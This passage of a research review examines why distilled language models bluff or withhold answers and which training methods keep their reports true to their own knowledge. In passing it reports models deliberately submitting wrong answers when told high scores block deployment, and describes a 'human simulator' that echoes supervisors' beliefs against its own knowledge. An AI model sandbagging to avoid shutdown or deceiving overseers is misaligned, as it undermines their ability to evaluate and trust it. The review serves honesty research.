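The averaging that leads a less informed student to bluff can also remove a teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher marks statements as true or false and is right 70% of the time. The student can identify the right label for every statement but cannot predict the teacher's errors. It reaches the lowest loss by giving the right label a probability of 70%, and if it then picks the more likely label, it is right every time. But if the teacher is wrong about all the longest statements, the student can predict those errors from length, and it reaches the lowest loss by copying them.

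Burns and colleagues confirmed with artificial teachers that how much a student improves on its teacher depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes. In one test, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its labels exactly, and it barely improved on the teacher. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random to give the same accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. Results also varied widely on real tasks when the researchers held the error rate fixed and changed only which examples were wrong.

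Later theoretical work developed the same idea. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three existing explanations for how students surpass their teachers: greater capacity, stronger constraints on how the student fits the data, and stopping training before the student absorbs the teacher's errors. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best one.

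The same reasoning suggests that students copy abstentions more easily than wrong answers. A teacher's mistakes about two films usually differ in wording and share no pattern, while its abstentions all say roughly the same thing and often cluster in subjects it knows little about. A few examples can therefore teach a student to abstain on questions about horse racing. This is an inference that Burns and colleagues' experiments did not test, because their teachers had to choose an answer every time.

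*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that uses a weak teacher's internal activity to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, so that developers can train the student only on those. This filter could remove a wrong answer like "Rogue One", but there is no obvious reason it would reject an honest "I don't know", which contains no wrong answer.

### When each knows something the other does not

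A teacher and student usually each have some knowledge the other lacks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, separated these two differences using 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks with two possible answers each. The teachers had 1–3 billion parameters and the students 7–9 billion. They used Burns and colleagues' modified loss, which made the students less likely to copy their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning would.

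Before training, the students were right 75.1% of the time. The teachers, which had trained on true labels for each task, were right 79.2% of the time. After learning from the teachers, the students reached 82.5%, while copies of the students trained on true labels reached 86.3%. The students therefore closed a little under half of the gap between their teachers and those copies.

Goel and colleagues then found that the student was right on 71.9% of the questions that the teacher got wrong and the copy trained on true labels got right. Since there were only two options, it gave the teacher's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. This share is the closest available measure of how often a student asserts a mistake against its own knowledge. On questions that the teacher got right and the copy got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed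 on by the teacher.

Both percentages probably include some noise. Two copies of a model trained on the same labels would also disagree on some questions, and a guess between two options is right half the time, so one right answer is a weaker sign of knowledge than Cheng and colleagues' ten right answers out of ten. Still, the results show why a student shouldn't ignore its teacher. A student that combined everything its teacher knew with everything its true-label copy knew would reach about 89%.

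The size of the gain depended on how different the two models were. Goel and colleagues measured similarity as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Students gained less from teachers that were more similar to them (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). Knowledge mismatch can therefore improve a student's accuracy. But these students had no option to abstain, so the experiment can't show whether the same mismatch made them worse at reporting what they knew.

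### Does on-policy distillation protect the student?

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text it is trained on. *ErrOPD* (2026) reports that whether a well-informed student avoids its teacher's mistakes depends on whether it already makes them. In one experiment, the teacher sometimes ended a list too early. A Qwen3 student that never did so stayed free of the error, but students that made it in as few as 0.11% of their responses reached at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 training steps. At a starting rate of 0.05%, the error did not spread.

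A student that firmly knows "Solo" may write "Rogue One" so rarely that the mistake stays below the threshold. Abstentions are a greater risk. Cheng and colleagues found phrases such as "I don't know" in very few of Llama-2-7b-chat's original responses, but a threshold of 0.11% is only about one response in 900. The threshold for ending lists may not hold for abstaining, since it differed even between two Qwen models. Still, the result suggests that having the student write the text is not enough to prevent withholding.

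*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that directly copying a weaker teacher limits the student to a less capable way of responding and damages its existing general abilities. It proposes applying the difference between a stronger and a weaker model to the student's own base model, and using the result as the teacher. The student then learns from the improvement between the two models instead of being held to the weaker model's level.

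### How harmful is withholding?

Gao considered this direction of mismatch generally less dangerous than bluffing, which is usually right for a single answer. Someone who asks about a drug dose may act on a confident, made-up answer but can look elsewhere after reading "I don't know."

Avoiding wrong answers can still mean losing many right ones. Compared with the student trained on its own labels, the one trained on Baichuan's labels lost about 4.6 right answers for every wrong answer it avoided. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a right one does good, which may well be true in medicine but is not for trivia.

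A stronger objection to Gao's view is that underestimating a model's knowledge, which Gao treated as a lesser problem, becomes a serious one if developers are checking for dangerous knowledge. The student trained on Baichuan's labels abstained on 89% of the questions. Anyone judging it by its responses would conclude that it knew the answers to about a tenth of them, although before training it had answered 45% correctly ten times out of ten. A model could similarly abstain when asked how to make a toxin because its teacher didn't know, and a user could later recover the method with another prompt or a little more training.

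Withholding is also harder than bluffing to notice from outside, because "I don't know" contains no claim that someone can check. Developers can detect withholding by testing the model before fine-tuning, as Cheng and colleagues did, but this requires access to the earlier version and a set of questions with known answers. A customer or outside auditor may have neither.

Mistakes that a student copies from its teacher can also be hard to notice because the teacher makes them too, so it is a poor judge of the student's work. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. They also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, so using another strong model as the judge may not help much.

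Burns and colleagues expected human supervisors to pose a further difficulty, because human errors could be much easier for a model to copy than a small model's errors. Their large models may have had little information about how a small model errs, but a future system will probably have detailed knowledge of what people believe. It might then learn to say what its supervisors would say, even where it knows better. They call such a model a human simulator. It would look honest to the people who trained it, because its reports would match their beliefs.

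## Can a bluffing student tell that it does not know?

A student can learn to report its ignorance only if its internal state differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. When this signal exists, the student bluffs because it fails to report it, and training can correct that by linking the signal to the words "I don't know". Without the signal, the student has no information on which to base an honest report, so its bluffs are no different from ordinary errors.

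The signal also has to be about the student's own knowledge. A model might have learned only which questions are hard for models in general. Knowing this would prevent many bluffs, but not the ones caused by mismatch. The *Solo* question is easy for any model trained on later text, so a student that judged by general difficulty would answer it.

### Predicting success before answering

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. For each TriviaQA question, the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model and recorded the share that were right. They then added a small extra output to the model and fine-tuned all of it to predict that share from the question alone.

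They counted a question as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right, and scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known question gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, scored 0.864 on new trivia questions.

The skill transferred unevenly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, the model scored 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on completing stories. Training on all four kinds of task raised these scores to 0.987, 0.881 and 0.853.

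The predictions also depended on information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall before the question raised this to 78%.

The model's ordinary answers were a poorer guide to what it didn't know. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", the model chose that option too rarely, and its accuracy and calibration both fell. A model can therefore have a signal of its own ignorance that doesn't show in its answers.

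### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty?

To test whether the predictions reflected what each model itself knew, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different pre-training data. Each model's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46–48% on questions that only it could answer, and about 41% on questions that only the other could. This small difference shows that the predictions contained a little self-knowledge.

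Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, argue that models have little or no self-knowledge. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. On MMLU questions, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This comparison is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because Llama answered about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done as well as either model.

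In a more informative experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were right. It reached an AUROC of 0.857 after training on Llama's record alone, and 0.890 after training on the records of eight models. Other models' mistakes helped it predict Llama's, so much of what makes an answer likely to be wrong must be common to many models.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found a reason such comparisons can miss self-knowledge. On about 80% of factual questions, two models of similar size either both succeed or both fail. A probe that reads one model's internal activity can therefore use signs of that model's success to predict the other's.

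Researchers trained probes on three models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe read a model's activity at the end of a question and predicted whether a model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, probes reading another model's activity usually predicted a model's success about as well as probes reading its own. The researchers then scored the same probes only on the knowledge mismatch between the two models, meaning the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. On this subset, a model's own activity gave the better prediction for factual questions but no advantage in mathematics.

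The factual advantage closed only about 5% of the gap between the other model's score and a perfect one, which is much less than five percentage points. The reported figures for TriviaQA imply that the models' own probes had an average AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the mismatched questions, which is close to chance. A student relying on a signal this weak would have to withhold many answers to avoid more than a few of the bluffs that mismatch causes.

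But Ashuach and colleagues note that models tend to be uncertain on the questions where they disagree. A film released after a student's training data ends is a much clearer gap in its knowledge, so the student might have a stronger signal that it does not know the answer.

Research on whether models can predict their own behaviour is also divided. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that, without special training, most models' predictions about themselves fitted their own behaviour no better than another model's. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model given a record of a model's past behaviour predicted its later behaviour better than the model itself did from the same record (a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations from other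 models that had given the same answers. These studies test predictions of behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence on whether a model can tell which facts it has stored.

### Features that mark unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

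One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-name feature was active on the invented film "20 Angry Men" but not on the real "12 Angry Men". Unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, which is the student's situation when asked about *Solo*.

The features also influence what the model writes. Ferrando and colleagues found them in the base model and altered them in the chat version. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about each kind of unknown name. Preventing the network from using that feature greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Chat training had apparently linked a signal from pre-training to refusing, and an honest student needs that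 link.

A student can recognise a name without knowing the answer, however. The student in the *Solo* example has read a lot about Han Solo, so it recognises his name in the question even though it does not know the film's title. A signal based only on whether names are familiar could therefore encourage the student to bluff.

Ferrando and colleagues searched for features that predict a chat model's wrong answers on questions it did not refuse. The best one in an earlier Gemma model scored an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the feature activated on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that a fire's cause is still under investigation. The model therefore had some information about its likely errors that had not led it to refuse.

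### Judging an answer once it exists

A model may have more to go on after it has produced a candidate answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they measured knowledge as

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

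One method ranked the answers using a probe that read the model's internal activity as it processed the question and an answer. The others used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. The probe's average K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based method (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

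One example shows how this can affect bluffing. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. When asked whether "BMW" was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 94%. The probe gave "BMW" only a 2% chance of being right and ranked "Volvo Buses" first. Gemma would have confirmed its wrong answer if asked, although its internal activity contained evidence against that answer.

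Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe with correctness labels, so its success doesn't show that the model itself uses the information the probe found. The probe was also far from perfect. Using it to choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied stored but inaccessible facts in larger models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club.

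GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both from 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33%. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

These results make it harder to separate what a student knows from what it does not. A developer who tests a student without letting it reason will label as unknown many facts that it could retrieve by reasoning. Training the student to abstain on those facts will teach it to withhold answers it could have given. Such a student may need better recall as well as more caution.

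### Training a model to report its faults

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report faults in its own responses. After responding to a prompt, the model writes a confession in which it lists the requirements the response should have met, judges whether the response met them, and notes any uncertainties. The response earns its usual reward. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, so admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the response.

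According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the OpenAI research, five tests of hallucination gave these results.

| | Confessed to a hallucination | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Response contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Response contained none | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed in 21% of the other cases. If it could not tell the two apart, it would have confessed equally often in both. This is good evidence that a model can give a false answer and still report the error when asked.

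The model may not have found these faults through self-knowledge, since another model reading the same response might have found them too. Barak and colleagues hope to study a related question, whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own responses than for another model's. They also report that the model failed to confess more often when a fault came from genuine confusion than when the misbehaviour was intentional. A distilled student may also fail to confess, because a student with no signal of its ignorance is genuinely confused.

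Much smaller models can also learn to flag what they do not know. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to add an "I don't know" tag to its answers to questions it had failed in all five attempts. On new questions, 92% of the tagged answers to general questions were wrong, along with 91% for medical questions and 78% for science questions. If the tags had been placed at random, about 70%, 82% and 37% of the tagged answers would have been wrong, matching the model's overall error rates. The tags were therefore informative, most clearly in science, but the figures imply that about 78% of the wrong science answers had no tag.

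### Does the signal survive distillation?

Training on another model's answers could erase the signal, or leave it intact but unconnected to what the student writes. To test this directly, researchers could fit a probe to the student before distillation and measure how well it predicts which questions the student can answer. After distillation, they would retest the student's knowledge, run the old probe, and fit a new one. If the old probe still worked, the signal would have survived unchanged, whereas if only the new one worked, the information would remain in a different form. A probe on another model would show how much of the prediction came from the general difficulty of the questions.

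Kadavath and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They fine-tuned each of two 12-billion-parameter models on records of which questions the other could answer. Model B learned to predict A's success as well as A did (an AUROC of 0.863 for both), while A predicted B's success less well than B did (0.846 compared with 0.872). A student can therefore learn the limits of a teacher's knowledge almost as well as its own, which is the fault the mismatch argument predicts. But the researchers did not report whether each model could still predict its own success after this training.

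Other kinds of fine-tuning leave at least part of the signal in place. The features Ferrando and colleagues found still worked after chat training, though Gemma's developers had included examples that encourage the model to decline, which a mismatched teacher might not supply. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests, so its probabilities still contained the information but were too extreme.

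In Zhang and colleagues' distillation experiments, the students' confidence scores also kept some signal of what the students didn't know, but the teacher was a copy of the student with extra context. A student that learns from a different model could plausibly keep some of this signal too, but these experiments don't establish that.

### Error, bluffing and lying

If a student says without hedging that the Han Solo film is *Rogue One*, its answer can be an error, a bluff or a lie, depending on what produced it.

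If the student has stored *Rogue One* as the title and reliably gives it, the answer is an honest error. Chi and colleagues (2025), whose work Ashuach and colleagues summarise, found that a model's internal activity looks the same whether it recalls a wrong fact or a right one. A signal of ignorance therefore can't help detect this kind of error.

A student bluffs if it cannot reliably produce a title but answers as if it could. Bluffing requires no aim beyond reproducing the kind of answer the student was trained on. If the student has a usable signal that it lacks the title, it could honestly answer "I don't know".

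To lie, the student must also have information that the statement is false or that it lacks the answer, and it must make the statement in order to give someone a false belief. A probe can show that the information is present, as in the Volvo example, but not that the model chose its answer to mislead. A later confession doesn't prove that the model lied either, because the model may have found the mistake only when it examined its response.

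Changing the consequences of an answer gives better evidence of intent. A student that has only copied its teacher's confidence should bluff whether or not it gains anything by being believed. Barak and colleagues describe a test in which a model is told that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. Some models wrote in their confessions that they had submitted incorrect answers. If a model answers correctly without that condition and incorrectly with it, mismatch can't explain the difference, because the model's knowledge is the same in both cases. The same comparison can distinguish a deceptive "I don't know" from an abstention that the student copied from a less informed teacher.

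## Which training methods keep a student's reports true to its own knowledge?

Training a student model to copy a teacher's answers doesn't reliably teach it to say "I don't know" when its internal signals indicate that it doesn't, because those answers reflect what the teacher knows. Developers can rewrite the answers to match what the student knows, limit what the student learns from them, or score the student's own answers instead of training it to copy.

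### Rewriting the answers for one student

The most direct remedy is to test the student before fine-tuning and change the training answers for the questions it gets wrong. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, adds an expression of uncertainty to those answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* refines this approach with knowledge-weighted fine-tuning.

1. The developer asks the untuned model each question five times, with a new set of three worked examples in the prompt each time.
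2. Another model compares each reply with the correct answer. The share of correct replies is the student's knowledge score for that question.
3. If the score is zero, the developer adds an "I don't know" tag after the correct answer.
4. Fine-tuning gives each example a weight of (5 × score + 1) / 6, so an answer the student always gets right counts six times as much as one it never does.

The student in the *Solo* case would still learn to write the title, but would then tag it as something it does not know. Putting the tag after the answer worked better than replacing the answer with the tag, probably because the student can then judge an answer it has already written.

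The researchers compared this method with R-Tuning on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024. They report the share of right answers that each student tagged, and the share of wrong answers tagged can be calculated from their other figures.

| Questions | Right answers tagged: R-Tuning | Right answers tagged: knowledge-weighted | Wrong answers tagged: R-Tuning | Wrong answers tagged: knowledge-weighted |
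|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 50% | 11% | 90% | 56% |
| Medical | 75% | 22% | 90% | 51% |
| Science | 44% | 4% | 74% | 22% |

The knowledge-weighted student tagged far fewer of its right answers, but it also left many more wrong ones untagged. Much of the difference therefore comes from a higher threshold for using the tag. The gap between the tagging rates for wrong and right answers, which shows how well the tag separates them, widened for general and medical questions but narrowed from 29 to 19 points in science.

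The way developers test the student's knowledge also matters. When the researchers accepted only exact matches to the reference answer, 40% of the science questions scored zero, compared with 14% when a model judged the replies. On general and medical questions, a human annotator agreed with the exact-match verdicts 63–71% of the time and with the judge's 93–94% of the time. Exact matching had wrongly marked many answers as unknown. The student trained on those labels tagged 19% of its correct science answers instead of 4%, so a poor test of the student has much the same effect as a less informed teacher.

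This approach needs correct answers, a reliable judge, and several replies per question from the student. The labels fit only that student, as Cheng and colleagues showed by training Llama on labels made for other models. The labels also describe what the student knew before fine-tuning, so they go out of date if the student learns the missing facts during training.

Dropping the unfamiliar examples takes less work, but the results are mixed. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 3 8B in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. The share of correct claims rose from 33% to 41% in biographies but fell from 70% to 66% in medical summaries. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, tested another filter that keeps familiar examples. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the average score on three factual tests rose by 0.3 points for one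 model and 1.9 for another, and fell by 4.3 for a third. Filtering also doesn't teach the student to abstain if every remaining example contains an answer.

### Lowering confidence in single tokens

In the answer "The film is called *Solo*", only the title depends on knowing the film. A developer could therefore train the student normally on most of the wording but use a different method for the tokens that state facts.

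PRISM does this in an ordinary distillation setting, with students that copy answers by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to more than 265,000 user requests. Xu and colleagues first mark the tokens that state facts and give each sentence a risk score, which is higher when its claims have less support. A sentence also inherits the risk of any sentence it relies on. For risky fact tokens, they add this term to the ordinary training loss:

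−α × log(1 − P)

Here P is the student's probability for the teacher's token, and α grows with the risk. The term lowers P only if the teacher's token is the student's first choice and would remain so afterwards. The student therefore keeps the teacher's answer but becomes less certain of it.

The average factual score rose by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The 0.5-point gain could be chance, since at other strengths of the extra term Qwen3-4B scored from 0.4 points below ordinary fine-tuning to 0.1 above it. All three tests supplied reference text and none measured abstention, so they provide little evidence about whether a student reports its own knowledge.

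PRISM's risk score also depends on the claim, not on what the student knows. "Solo" is true and well supported, so it should receive a low score. A student that lacks the fact would then learn to state it at nearly full strength. The method is therefore better suited to handling a teacher's unsupported claims than to handling knowledge mismatch.

SEAL, a method from 2025, uses the student's own predictions instead. When the teacher's next token is not the student's top prediction, training shifts part of the target probability to a refusal token. This needs no answer key or repeated sampling. However, the two tokens may differ only because the student would word the same answer differently, so the method could teach it to refuse questions it can answer.

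In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, SEAL was at most 2 points less accurate than knowledge-weighted fine-tuning on the kinds of questions used in training, and about 4 points less accurate on two other question sets. The scoring counted every refusal as wrong, so some of this gap may come from justified refusals.

### Teaching the missing facts first

Liu and colleagues removed the mismatch by giving the student the facts before it learned to answer. They stored these facts in a small set of added weights that they could later remove.

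1. They train the first set of added weights, the knowledge module, on statements of every fact that the training answers require.
2. They freeze this module and train another, the skill module, on the answers themselves. The student now has each fact stored, so it can learn to answer from stored facts without learning to invent them.
3. They remove the knowledge module and keep the skill module, which has to work with whatever the student knew originally.

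The facts can be invented. Pre-training can't have included the life of a person who doesn't exist, so developers know what the student knows about that person without testing the student. Liu and colleagues also built several knowledge modules containing different facts about the same invented people. The skill module had to produce a different biography with each one, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a single text.

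They then asked the student for biographies of real people, and 45.3% of its claims were correct, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. When they fine-tuned the same model directly on the invented biographies, without the knowledge module, the figure fell to 15.4%. This last student could not have known the facts it was trained on, which is an extreme case of mismatch, and its result is good evidence that training on unfamiliar answers encourages fabrication. Direct training on invented facts did less harm in other tasks, lowering accuracy from 70% to 64% in medical summaries and from 46% to 45% on short questions.

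The improved student also wrote less, making 16 claims per biography (about 7 right and 9 wrong), compared with about 21 (7 right and 14 wrong) after ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy improved mainly because it left out false claims, as it should if it was learning the limits of its knowledge. It was still the most accurate when Liu and colleagues compared methods at similar numbers of claims.

To check the mechanism, the researchers gave the student two new knowledge modules that contradicted each other about the same invented people. The student's answers matched whichever module was present about 95% of the time. Without either module, it did no better than a student that had never trained on invented people. The skill module had also stored almost none of its own training facts. On its own, it answered 4% of questions about them, compared with 58% after direct fine-tuning.

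The method can also teach the student to abstain. The developer leaves some invented facts out of the knowledge module and changes the answers about those facts to "I don't know". On real questions, this did only slightly better than labelling real data by whether the student knew the answer. The student still withheld 33.6% of the answers it knew, down from 35.5%.

Prerequisite learning requires access to the student's weights and another model to write the facts and answers. A developer distilling a real teacher would have to list every fact in the teacher's answers and store them all before distillation. The method serves a different purpose from Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, which protects facts the student already has but does not teach it when to abstain.

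### The case for reinforcement learning

Schulman and Goldberg both concluded that copying could not solve the problem on its own. In the talk summarised by The Decoder, Schulman argued that behaviour cloning can teach a model how to express uncertainty, question a premise or admit an error, but not when. For that, he proposed reinforcement learning, which can adjust when the model does these things based on its own successes and failures.

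In Goldberg's explanation, a student that writes its own answers may guess correctly a few times and start to learn to guess. But most invented answers are wrong, so over many questions guessing scores badly, and the student does better by using its stored knowledge or abstaining. The score depends on whether the student's own answer is right, regardless of what the teacher knows.

He also argues more generally, from learning theory, that a careless demonstrator can mislead a learner by leaving out the cases that matter, because demonstrations provide only positive examples. If the learner can try its own answers and is truthfully told which are wrong, such omissions can't keep it in error. In the *Solo* case, a scorer can penalise the student for inventing a title.

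Reinforcement learning can reward abstentions only if the model sometimes writes "I don't know", so Goldberg suggests starting with some supervised examples of abstaining. The model may then abstain too often. He proposes a high score for a right answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer, but warns that the balance is hard to get right.

### When does it pay to answer?

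The scores determine how sure the student should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer scores +1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −p. If the student's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − p × (1 − c).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives c × (1 + p) > p, so the student should answer only if

c > p / (1 + p).

| Penalty p | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | At 60% | At 90% |
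|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected score than an honest "I don't know". A student that gives "Solo" a 30% chance of being correct should say "Solo" if the penalty is 0 and abstain if it is 1 or 3. The same rule gives the 60% threshold in Kang and colleagues' experiment, where the scores were equivalent to a penalty of 1.5.

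This rule still depends on the student's internal signal. Suppose a student can answer 50 of 100 questions and never guesses correctly on the rest. If it can tell which 50 it knows, any penalty above zero favours answering only those. Otherwise, it has to treat every question as having a 50% chance of a correct answer. With a penalty of 0.5 it should then answer everything, bluffing 50 times, and with a penalty of 3 it should abstain on everything, withholding 50 correct answers. Reinforcement learning can connect an existing signal to the student's behaviour, but the score contains no information about a question the student hasn't tried.

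Wei and colleagues tested a reward of this kind in TruthRL. It gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. They report fewer wrong answers across several sets of factual questions.

The scorer must also be able to tell true claims from false ones. The Decoder reports that Schulman saw this as the weak point of OpenAI's methods at the time. Human raters often lacked the information to check a claim, and the reward model learned only which of two answers they preferred, not how much better or more accurate it was. Long answers are harder to score because they usually mix true and false statements. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on automatic fact-checks raised the share of correct biographical claims only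 from 32.7% to 33.2%.

### Tests that reward guessing

Many of the tests that developers use to compare models give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave credit only for correct results. The tenth allowed partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained fabrications.

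Suppose two students each know 60 of 100 answers. One abstains on the other 40 questions, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. Ordinary grading, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, gives the honest student 60 points and the bluffing student 64. A developer who keeps whichever version scores highest on an ordinary benchmark could therefore undo the effect of careful labelling. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the honest student would still score 60, but the bluffing student would score −44.

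The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the same rule solved for the penalty. The penalty is 1 at a 50% threshold, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%, although the paper lists 2 for 75%. Stating the threshold matters because it determines when a model should abstain. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often will score better under some penalties and one that rarely abstains will score better under others, but a model that is told the threshold could adapt and score best under all of them. Researchers could also vary the threshold to check whether a model answers only when its confidence is high enough.

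*Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that ordinary grading favours guessing, but it does not measure how much of the bluffing in current models comes from grading. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, described the work in a talk as entirely theoretical.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A student can also state how confident it is instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, in which the model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

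R = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is c, the expected reward works out as

c² − (q − c)².

The reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance. An honest report earns c² on average, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also has a reason to choose its best answer. For a title with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns an average of 0.09, and stating 100% earns −0.40. Stating 100% always earns the same as answering with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, and stating 0% earns the same as abstaining, but the calibration reward also lets the model state any confidence in between.

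Some ways of rewarding honest confidence can favor deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that honestly reports 30% confidence in its answer would score −0.31 on average, but it would score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore requires a penalty with a fixed maximum, such as the squared difference between the stated confidence and the answer's correctness (1 or 0).

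In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than in the base model, according to MIT News. The calibration reward reversed this in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy, and calibration also improved on six datasets the model had not been trained on. But in Zhang and colleagues' work, two other attempts to penalise misplaced confidence lowered Qwen3's accuracy in chemistry by about 10 points. Whether calibration can improve without reducing accuracy may therefore depend on the form of the reward and the task.

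Calibration rewards need a checker and many attempts by the student, but they don't need a separate test of what the student knows, because the checker scores each attempt against the truth. Unlike fixed labels, they also adapt as the student learns new facts.

### Did reinforcement learning make InstructGPT less truthful?

A reader of Goldberg's post cited the strongest early evidence against Schulman and Goldberg, an InstructGPT figure in which the supervised models made up information less often than the ones trained with reinforcement learning.

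The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), defines hallucination as making up information in closed-domain tasks such as summarisation. The prompt supplies the information in these tasks, and Goldberg exempts them from his argument, so the paper's hallucination figure doesn't test his claim about copying.

The reinforcement learning also differed from the kind recommended in the argument. Human raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a reward model learned their preferences. During training, the raters prioritised helpfulness over truthfulness when the two conflicted. The reward had no fixed penalty for a wrong answer and no neutral score for abstaining. Training also started from the supervised model and penalised large departures from it, so some habits learned by copying could have survived.

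In a more relevant test from the same paper, the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were not certain of the right answer, then asked them questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The reinforcement-trained models tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, while the original GPT-3 more often stated falsehoods with confidence. However, the reinforcement-trained models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison can't show which stage was responsible.

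The objection is right that reinforcement learning does not guarantee truthfulness. AI Engineer's account of a talk at its 2026 conference makes a similar point. Training on human preferences can reward persuasive errors, but it is not the only source of fabrication and does not necessarily increase it.

### Why on-policy distillation is not enough

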